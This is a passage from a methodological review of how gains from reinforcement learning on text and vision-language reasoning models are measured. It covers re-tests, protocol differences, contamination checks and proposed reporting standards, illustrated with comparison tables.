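| Model and starting point | Gain in Hochlehnert and colleagues | Gain in Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1, from R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
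| Open-RS2, from R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Open-RS3, from R1-Distill-1.5B | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| STILL-3, from R1-Distill-1.5B | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| DeepScaleR, from R1-Distill-1.5B | +4.6 | +6.2 |
| Oat-Zero-1.5B, from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +10.4 | +7.8 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.7 | +10.6 |

The two re-tests agree well on which models gained nothing and which gained a lot, even though the Oat-Zero results in the second re-test are less precise than the rest. The Oat-Zero scores on AIME and AMC all correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, which suggests that each problem was run once instead of 32 times.

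The starting model's score was hard to measure even in these re-tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues report 51.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, whereas Tu and colleagues report 66.7% on what is probably the same test. Their scores for Oat-Zero-1.5B differ by less than a point, so its gain is 21.8 points in the first re-test and 7.5 in the second.

The appendix also shows that newer RL models improved on the distilled models they were trained from. Skywork-OR1-7B averages 6.5 points more than R1-Distill-7B, and AceReason-14B also averages 6.5 points more than R1-Distill-14B. Nvidia's Nemotron-1.5B v2 gains 12.2 points over the same starting model that Open-RS failed to improve. On AIME 2025, the three models gain 12.2, 17.7 and 8.9 points, respectively. All three came out after that competition, so their training data could have included its problems. Still, the weak results of early 2025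 evidently reflect the training recipes used then more than a limit on what RL can add to a distilled model.

### Re-runs of multimodal models

There seems to be no independent re-test of this size for multimodal reasoning models, so the evidence comes from smaller studies and from papers that re-ran competing models.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, come closest to an independent re-test. They compared five open reasoning models with their original versions on six kinds of perception task and six kinds of reasoning task, with one answer per question. The overall improvement was often marginal. They suggest that RLVR on mathematics problems improved mathematics at the expense of other abilities. An average over twelve tasks can hide such an improvement, since a 6-point gain on mathematics alone would raise the average by only half a point.

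In the same study, prompting ordinary models to reason step by step instead of answering directly, without any training, raised their mathematics scores by 6.1 points on average and lowered their object-counting scores by 4.8. If a paper compares a base model that answers directly with a trained model that reasons step by step, several points of the gain could come from the prompt.

Zhang and Liao provide the largest set of scores for released models, as comparisons for their own method. They list eleven models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all scored with exact match and avg@8. They also trained the base model with plain GRPO and DAPO. The table shows a selection.

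| Model | We-Math | LogicVista | Average of seven tests | Lead over plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1 | 42.5 | 34.7 | −9.2 |
| Plain GRPO | 65.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | – |
| Plain DAPO | 66.2 | 45.9 | 45.0 | +1.1 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 65.2 | 39.2 | 41.1 | −2.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 65.6 | 43.9 | 42.7 | −1.1 |
| NoisyRollout | 63.8 | 46.3 | 43.6 | −0.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 64.2 | 47.3 | 43.6 | −0.2 |
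| VL-Rethinker | 67.7 | 45.6 | 45.2 | +1.4 |
| R1-ShareVL | 69.8 | 46.8 | 45.7 | +1.8 |
| VPPO | 70.0 | 46.3 | 47.6 | +3.7 |

All eleven released models beat the base model, by 6 to 13 points on average. Four of them score below plain GRPO, and a fifth, Perception-R1, scores just below plain DAPO. A standard algorithm therefore achieves most of the gain over the base model. The released models were trained on different data, so these scores don't show that their methods are worse than GRPO.

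The gains of 6 to 13 points are probably overestimates. On average, the eleven models gain 21 points on We-Math but only 3 on LogicVista. The base model's We-Math score of 46.1% is also far below the 61% and 63% that two other groups measured for the same model. With those base scores, the average We-Math gain would be 4 to 6 points, although the trained models might also have scored somewhat higher in those groups' evaluations.

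Zhang and Liao used a single pipeline, but they probably didn't re-run PAPO-G-7B, because its scores on four tests exactly match the originally published ones. Averages of eight sampled runs on tests of this size typically differ by a few tenths of a point from one evaluation to the next, so four exact matches are very unlikely by chance.

There are few published scores to compare with multimodal re-runs. The large mismatches for PAPO-G-7B on MathVerse and MiMo-VL-7B on MathVision in earlier sections probably come from differences in protocol and don't show how much training helped.

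#### Repeated training runs

In *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025) built a transparent framework for RL on vision-language models and ran every experiment three times. In one setup, they trained on about 5,000 text-heavy mathematics problems and tested on 100 MathVerse problems. In the other, they trained on Geometry3K and tested on its usual 601 items. The table shows accuracy with nearly greedy decoding, averaged over the three runs.

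| Starting model | Test | Before training | RL, mean over epochs | RL, best epoch | SFT, mean over epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MathVerse | 11.0 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Geometry3K | 23.1 | 31.1 | 34.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVerse | 28.0 | 31.8 | 38.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Geometry3K | 40.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | – |

RL raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MathVerse by 3.8 points averaged over epochs and by 10.3 points at the best epoch. The average probably understates the gain because it includes the start of training. The best-epoch figure overstates it because Ma and colleagues chose that epoch by its score on the test, which has only 100 items. On Geometry3K's validation items, the model's average score fell from 35.3% to 34.6%, although Ma and colleagues conclude that RL consistently improved on the model before RL.

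SFT did badly here but well in the text re-test, probably because the training examples differed. Ma and colleagues used textbook solutions and repeated them for up to 30 epochs, whereas OpenThinker was trained on a strong model's long reasoning. Neither study supports a general ranking of SFT and RL.

#### Tests outside mathematics

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL starting points on five perception tests. All eight were less accurate than their starting points about what was in the picture, and models trained with SFT and then RL generally lost more accuracy than those trained with RL alone. On the paper's own benchmark, which mixes perception and reasoning, the starting models were typically better at perception and worse at reasoning. The reasoning gains therefore look real on that benchmark, but a suite of mathematics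 tests would miss the losses in perception.

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, compared large "thinking" models with non-thinking ones from the same family on 281 new questions with images, including diagrams, puzzles and guessing where a photo was taken. It ran each question four times and found no notable gains from thinking. The team later saw a large improvement on these questions with a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, so the result applies to the models of mid-2025. The test could also have missed differences of several points, because each category had only 30 to 44 questions.

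### Finishing, reliability and reach

Even a gain that survives a re-test can mean different things. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 text-only RL models with their starting points, all of which already wrote long reasoning. Yang's analysis begins with a simple product:

accuracy = share of answers finished within the token limit × share of finished answers that are correct

The change in accuracy then splits into two parts:

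finishing = change in the share finished × RL model's accuracy on finished answers

reliability = starting model's share finished × change in accuracy on finished answers

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 67.5%. Of the 25.5-point gain, 22.5 points (0.30 × 0.75) come from finishing more answers and 3 points (0.60 × 0.05) come from getting more of the finished answers right.

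Yang separates out a third part, reach, which concerns problems where the starting model finished eight answers and got all eight wrong. Reach is the RL model's score on these problems minus the starting model's score on problems where the RL model finished eight answers and got all eight wrong. The subtraction matters because a model can fail all eight attempts at a problem it sometimes solves.

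The main set has 300 physics problems, and each model was tested at the token limit used in its training. For the four models whose starting point often ran out of tokens, finishing added an average of 7.8 points and reliability added 0.2. For the other sixteen, finishing added 0.2 and reliability added 3.2. Reach added an average of 0.3 points across all twenty models and never more than 2.1 on any of the four physics and mathematics sets.

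Giving the starting models more tokens recovered much of the gain from finishing more answers within the limit, without any training. On problems where the RL models did better at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. Finishing more answers within a tight limit is useful to anyone who pays for tokens, but the gain shrinks or disappears when the limit is generous.

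If the starting model solves a problem once in eight attempts and the RL model solves it every time, Yang's definition counts the whole improvement as reliability, even though a user would notice it. The small reach therefore does not show that RL teaches nothing new. The main physics set also left less room for reach because it contained only problems that a related model could sometimes solve, but a harder set without this filter gave similar results (−0.6 to 1.8 points).

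Results with several attempts per problem follow the same pattern. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 fell from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, while the lead of s1.1, an SFT model, grew from 5.7 to 13.5. On Geometry3K, Ma and colleagues' RL-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.3% with eight attempts, compared with 69.4% before training.

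In a small experiment, Yang also trained one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on physics problems. It improved on new problems because it finished more of its answers, while its reliability stayed flat. Yang's main study excludes models that answer in a few hundred tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is one of these, so its gains may divide differently between finishing and reliability.

### Artefacts or badly measured gains

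The re-tests are open to two interpretations. Either most reported gains are artefacts of evaluation, or RL produces real gains that papers measure badly.

The case that reported gains are artefacts is strongest for Open-RS. Its published AIME 2024 score for the third model, Open-RS3, was about 16 points higher than the score in either re-test. In the two re-tests, the average gain of the three Open-RS models was between −0.5 and 0.6 points. On physics, Yang measured a change of 0.3 points for Open-RS3 (95% interval −0.7 to 1.4). Chandak and colleagues' analysis of low base scores also supports this interpretation, but they could not re-test the trained models.

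Most of the other evidence suggests that the gains are real. Two groups with different software settings found nearly the same improvement for Oat-Zero-7B, and several later models gained 6 to 12 points over strong distilled ones. In Yang's study, reliability rose in all sixteen models whose starting model usually finished its answers. On problems that both the starting and trained models finished, the rise was statistically clear in twelve of the sixteen. Contamination could still inflate some of the mathematics gains, but it is a less likely explanation for the gains on physics, which made up little or none of most models' RL data.

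Tu and colleagues consider RLVR effective on tasks with checkable answers, but they would treat gains in "reasoning" as provisional until evaluations give the compared models the same number of attempts and check for contamination. The text results support this position better than they support dismissing the gains altogether.

It is fairly well established that RL raises the mathematics scores of multimodal models, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In most of the re-runs, average mathematics scores were higher after RL than for the base model. For example, two RL-trained models gained 2 to 3 points on MathLens's original diagrams. Estimated gains for models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B range from about 1 to 13 points, and much of that range comes from differences in how well each group measured the base model.

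The evidence that one multimodal method beats another is weaker. Plain GRPO and DAPO match or beat about half of the released models in Zhang and Liao, and most of the others lead by less than 3 points. Differences in training data or a favorable training seed can each produce a gap that large.

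## Practices proposed to make results comparable

Most of the faults described so far have at least a partial remedy. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend practices for evaluating reasoning models, and Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard that a paper should meet before readers treat its gains as reliable. Both proposals come from work on text-only models.

| Subject | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
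|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware | code in a container, with instructions for GPUs that anyone can rent | – |
| Sampling settings | tuned for each model, then fixed across tasks | shared by the base and trained models |
| Answers per item | – | the same number for both models, with a plot of accuracy against that number |
| Repeats | at least ten seeds on small tests, with mean and standard deviation | at least three seeds, with mean and interval or standard deviation |
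| Prompt and length | the model's own chat template and a generous token limit | exact templates published |
| Reading answers | an extractor that copes with varied formats and checks mathematical equivalence | if an LLM judges, the same outputs scored under several judge prompts |
| Unanswered questions | – | share not attempted, accuracy on items both models attempted, calibration |
| Contamination | – | text matching, completion of partial questions, and at least one clean test |
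| Publication | code, prompts and model outputs | dataset versions, prompts and filtering rules |

The first list mostly covers how to measure each model's score accurately, while the second is more about what a higher score means. For example, a model's score can rise because it attempts questions it used to leave unanswered. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size and family left 102. On the questions both attempted, the reasoning model was less accurate (10.5% against 12.5%), and its confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

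Neither list covers image size or preprocessing. The repeats in both lists also seem to be over decoding seeds, so a paper could follow either list with a single training run. Tu and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to multimodal models. They also left out one of their own requirements, matching test items against the training data, because it needs extra infrastructure and access to that data.

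### Re-running and retraining comparators

Running every model through one pipeline removes differences in protocol from the reported gain. The compute required depends on the number and length of the answers. MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision, We-Math, DynaMath, LogicVista and MMMU-Pro have about 16,900 items in total, so eight answers per item make 135,000 answers per model and 1.6 million for a table of twelve models. On 100 problems, Zhang and Liao measured an average of 418 tokens for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers and 547 for its wrong ones. At those lengths, each model would generate about 65 million tokens, compared with 1.4 billion for a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens per answer.

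A results table for the Stable-MM-R1 method shows the risk of skipping this step. Ye and colleagues say they scored all the open models in it by majority vote, where a model answers each question eight times and its most frequent answer counts. (They call this Pass@8, although it isn't pass@8 in the usual sense.) But their scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 68.2 on MathVista and 25.1 on MathVision, are identical to Alibaba's published scores, so the team probably copied them. Majority voting usually raises accuracy, so it may account for part of the 28.0-point gain they report on MathVision.

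Comparing Stable-MM-R1 with a retrained baseline, plain GRPO, is more informative because the same team trained both from the same base model. On MathVision, plain GRPO scored 50.1. Stable-MM-R1 scored 53.1 in one table and 54.7 in another, so its lead is 3.0 or 4.6 points.

Retraining takes much more compute than re-running. One GRPO run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B took Xiao and colleagues 58.3 hours on eight A800 GPUs. Retraining also requires choosing which checkpoint to use. Ye and colleagues report each baseline's highest score before step 250, because their GRPO and DAPO runs often deteriorated after that. This favors the baselines if the new method's score comes from a fixed step. If that score is also a peak, both scores are probably too high.

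### Containers and shared toolkits

A container packages the evaluation code with the exact versions of the software it needs. Publishing one takes little effort and removes one source of unexplained differences in results. It doesn't control which hardware is used, so Hochlehnert and colleagues add instructions for renting one type of GPU.

A shared toolkit makes it easier to use the same prompts and scoring for every model. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), which tests models that both understand and generate images, uses LMMs-Eval wherever possible, with greedy decoding and a cap on answer length. Models that don't work with the toolkit run in their own software, with the same prompts, length limits and decoding. A shared toolkit can still misread answers. For example, VLMEvalKit's default rules misread Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on MMMU, giving it a score of 8.9%.

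Two evaluations can use the same toolkit and benchmark name but test different items. *Uni-LaDiR* (2026) lists the split, number of items and scoring unit for each of its eleven visual benchmarks. For VisuLogic, it specifies the original 1,000 questions because the copy now online has 1,003 rows. If the only change is three added questions, a score can change by at most 0.3 points, but comparing two models item by item still requires matching the questions first.

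Providers can change a commercial model without renaming it, so *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for language models in software engineering, calls for reporting the exact model version and the date and time of the run. It also warns that setting a seed doesn't make results reproducible unless the provider guarantees it.

### Repeated runs, intervals and paired tests

The open library that comes with *ReasonBENCH* already runs repeated trials of text models and reports confidence intervals and costs. It is harder to state which kind of random variation an interval covers.

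*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), a study of five text models, reports uncertainty well. It averages each problem's results over the training seeds, then resamples the problems to get an interval for the difference between two training conditions. It states that this interval reflects the limited number of test problems but not variation between training runs. It therefore also lists the difference for each training seed, and all 15 are positive.

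A ranking of many models should also be checked for stability. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) repeatedly resampled the prompts of a small evaluation of eight text models and ranked the models again each time. The two lowest-ranked models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in only 27–48%. Such a ranking identifies the worst model much more reliably than the best. Sarkar recommends reporting this stability with any ranking, along with the raw outputs of each run and the date of measurement.

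Intervals over items require almost no extra computation, whereas repeated training requires more than any other practice. Xiao and colleagues compared their method with DAPO on Qwen3.5-9B using three seeds. One run with their method took 89.2 hours on eight GPUs, and one with GRPO took 86.1. If DAPO takes about as long as GRPO, the four additional runs took about 350 hours, or two weeks. Doing the same for their other two base models would have taken roughly another three and a half weeks. Repeating training on one base model is a reasonable compromise, as long as the paper doesn't apply the resulting interval to the others.

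### Equal sampling budgets

Giving both models the same number of attempts and plotting accuracy against it doesn't require a separate run for each number. If c of n answers to an item are correct, then

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25%, pass@4 is 79% and pass@8 is 100%. Averaging these estimates over all items gives the full curve up to k = 8.

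Two models that produce the same number of answers may use different amounts of computation. If a trained model writes three times as many tokens per answer as the base model, the base model could make three attempts with the same computation. Reporting average answer length would let readers account for this.

### Saved outputs and second extractors

Lyu recommends three low-effort ways to detect gains that come from answer format: name the extractor behind each score, report how often it finds an answer in the base model's outputs, and rescore the saved outputs with a second extractor. The second can be done before training starts, and the third can be done on a laptop. Even the first is sometimes skipped. Lyu examined 17 published results for RL-trained and other reasoning models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics and code, and found three with no statement of how the answers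 were scored.

A second extractor can also be wrong. In a pilot with a Llama-3.1-8B model and its RL-trained successor, Lyu's own extractor showed a loss of 19 points because the trained model gave its answers in different places, which the extractor didn't search. When two extractors disagree by this much, someone has to read a sample of the outputs.

Publishing a model's output for each item lets others run paired comparisons and rescore answers if the key is corrected. Degtiarev and colleagues added six benchmark checks to VLMEvalKit that use the files the toolkit already saves and need only one additional run per model, without images. However, on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions, the checks did no better than chance at separating questions that need the image from questions that the image only supplements.

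The same project shows why raw outputs matter. An early version of its software filled in missing model answers from the answer key, an error that a reader could not have found from the final scores alone. After the team fixed it, the number of items on which all models agreed on an answer that differed from the key rose elevenfold.

File size limits can make it hard to publish all of a study's outputs. Lyu's study produced 264 output files, but only eight fit within the preprint server's limit, so readers have to request the rest.

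### What overlap checks can exclude

Ye and colleagues compared their roughly 189,000 training examples with their test sets. A text filter removed any training question whose estimated Jaccard similarity to a test question was above 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of words or short phrases that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. A second filter used image hashes to remove visual duplicates.

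Suppose a test contains the question "A right triangle has legs 6 and 8. Find the hypotenuse." The table compares three possible training questions with this one by counting single words.

| Training question | Similarity | Result at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| the identical text | 1.00 | removed |
| the same text with legs 5 and 12 | 0.69 | kept |
| "The two shorter sides of a right triangle measure 6 and 8. How long is the longest side?" | 0.33 | kept |

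The third question rewords the test question but looks less similar to it than the second question does, even though the second is a different problem. Short questions such as "Find x." cause false matches, because their text matches even when the diagrams are unrelated.

Ye and colleagues' checks make it unlikely that many exact copies remain, but the image filter would normally miss a redrawn triangle, so they can't rule out reworded problems with new diagrams. The checks also don't cover the base model's pretraining data. It would help to report the gain again without any test items that a looser filter flags.

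### New, private, regenerated and cleaned tests

Newly written questions are the best protection against memorized answers, but they take expert time to write and check. Once the questions are public, models released later may have trained on them.

Tests that regenerate their questions, such as DynaMath, can produce new items with almost no effort. This protects against memorized answers, but if the generator is public, a developer can train on thousands of its outputs, and scores would then reflect practice on the test's templates.

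Private tests keep the answers, and sometimes the questions, from developers. MathVista has a private portion, but papers usually report scores on the public testmini items. The operator of a private test needs computing time to run each new model. If the questions are secret, evaluating a commercial model means sending them to its provider.

Cleaned benchmarks such as DatBench are the cheapest option for users, who can often rescore saved answers, but cleaning does nothing about contamination.

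### Where the proposals conflict

#### Tuned or shared settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model, whereas *UniG2U-Bench* uses greedy decoding for all models. Xiao and colleagues ran each released competing model with the settings from its own repository. Those settings range from greedy decoding to temperature 1.0, and from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens per answer.

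On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, their method leads its strongest rival, VGPO, by 2.44 points. VGPO's score comes from one greedy answer per question, while theirs is an average over eight sampled answers, so the two scores also differ in decoding. This probably matters little here, because another rival, VPPO, ran with the same settings as their method and trails it by 2.73 points.

The right decoding settings depend on the claim. Someone choosing between finished models wants each one at its best settings. A paper that credits a gain to its training method should use the same settings for both models, chosen on questions outside the test. It could then repeat the comparison with greedy decoding or another temperature and report whether the order changes. Repeating it roughly doubles the compute needed for evaluation, but the total is still small compared with retraining.

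#### Frozen or refreshed benchmarks

Keeping a benchmark fixed lets readers compare papers from different years, but its questions gradually leak into training data. Replacing the questions avoids this but makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones. For example, it is uncertain how much AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 differ in difficulty. Running the same few models on both editions would show how scores on one relate to scores on the other, though less reliably if those models have memorized the old edition.

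#### Private or open tests

Keeping a test private conflicts with most of the other practices, because outsiders can't correct the answer key, check for overlap with training data or rescore the outputs of a test they can't see. But publishing the outputs puts worked solutions to the test questions online, where later models may train on them. A private test's operator could publish only each model's mark on each numbered question, which would allow a paired comparison but not an audit of the questions.

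### Rules and practice in late 2026

There seems to be no conference or toolkit rule that requires multimodal papers to repeat training, report paired intervals or check for overlap. Conferences do use checklists, which make omissions visible but don't prevent them. The checklist in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a question about whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. The answer given is "No," with the explanation that the study reports counts and doesn't claim statistical significance.

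Toolkits influence practice mostly through their defaults. Degtiarev and colleagues believe their benchmark-quality checks are the first in a mainstream toolkit for vision-language models. Their software also saves the code version, command and generation settings of every run.

The next table shows what three papers from September to November 2026 did. Each paper proposes a new RLVR method and tests it on models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The count covers only the main texts and Xiao and colleagues' appendix on training and evaluation, so supplementary material could add to it.

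| Practice | Xiao and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Zhang and Liao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained their own GRPO and DAPO baselines | yes | yes | yes |
| Ran the released rivals again | yes, with each rival's own settings | unclear | yes, though they probably copied one model's scores |
| Confidence interval for a gain | for one of three base models | no | no |
| Repeated training | three seeds on one of three base models | no | no |
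| Overlap check | none described | text and images | none described |

All three papers retrained their baselines, which is the most useful practice for judging a method. Only one reported an uncertainty interval or repeated training, and a different one checked for data overlap. Three papers are too few to estimate how common these practices are. Outside this sample, the LIFE-VLR paper from November also used three training seeds, although it studies models that don't write out their reasoning.

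Even the most careful of the three papers, by Xiao and colleagues, leaves the untrained models' scores out of its main table. They appear only in a smaller comparison on three other tests, where Qwen3.5-9B averages 77.5% before training, 75.8% after plain GRPO and 78.7% after the new method. The new method's gain is 3.0 points over GRPO but only 1.3 over the untrained model.

A larger audit also found that few papers repeat training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on how RL for language models assigns credit to individual steps, and found evidence of repeated training in 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents or mixed settings. An earlier version also listed the papers' reported gains, but the current one omits the list because the models, data and evaluation conditions differ too much for a valid ranking.

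### One gain reported in two ways

Suppose a new method improves Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVista. A typical paper today might report this as "Our method raises accuracy from 68.2% to 71.2% and outperforms GRPO." The table shows a fuller report of the same imaginary result.

| What the paper reports | Imaginary result |
|---|---|
| Test | all 1,000 testmini items, downloaded on October 1, 2026 |
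| Models | base model, plain GRPO and the new method, all run by the same team; both methods use the same data and number of training steps |
| Protocol | full prompt; temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, eight answers per item; at most 8,192 tokens and 1,280 visual tokens; GPU type, number format and container |
| Accuracy (avg@8) | base model 68.2%, GRPO 70.1%, new method 71.2%; the last two are means of three training runs, each scored at its final step |
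| Gain over the base model | 3.0 points; 95% interval over items 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Gain over GRPO | 1.1 points; 1.9, 0.2 and 1.2 for the three training seeds; 95% interval over seeds −1.0 to 3.2 |
| Answers found by the extractor | base model 98.9%, new method 99.4% |
| Gain with a second extractor | 2.7 points |
| Accuracy without images | base model 35.1%, new method 36.0% |
| Overlap | 14 test items share an image with the training data; the gain without them is 2.8 points |
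| Average answer length | base model 430 tokens, new method 610 |
| Published files | model weights, and every output with its item number and mark |

From the short version, a reader can't tell whether the three-point gain comes from the method, the training data or a copied base score. The full version shows that the training as a whole very probably improved the model's accuracy on this kind of question, and that answer format and the known overlap explain little of the gain. Plain GRPO achieves 1.9 of the 3.0 points on the same data. The new method may add about one more point, but three training runs are too few to tell whether that advantage is real.
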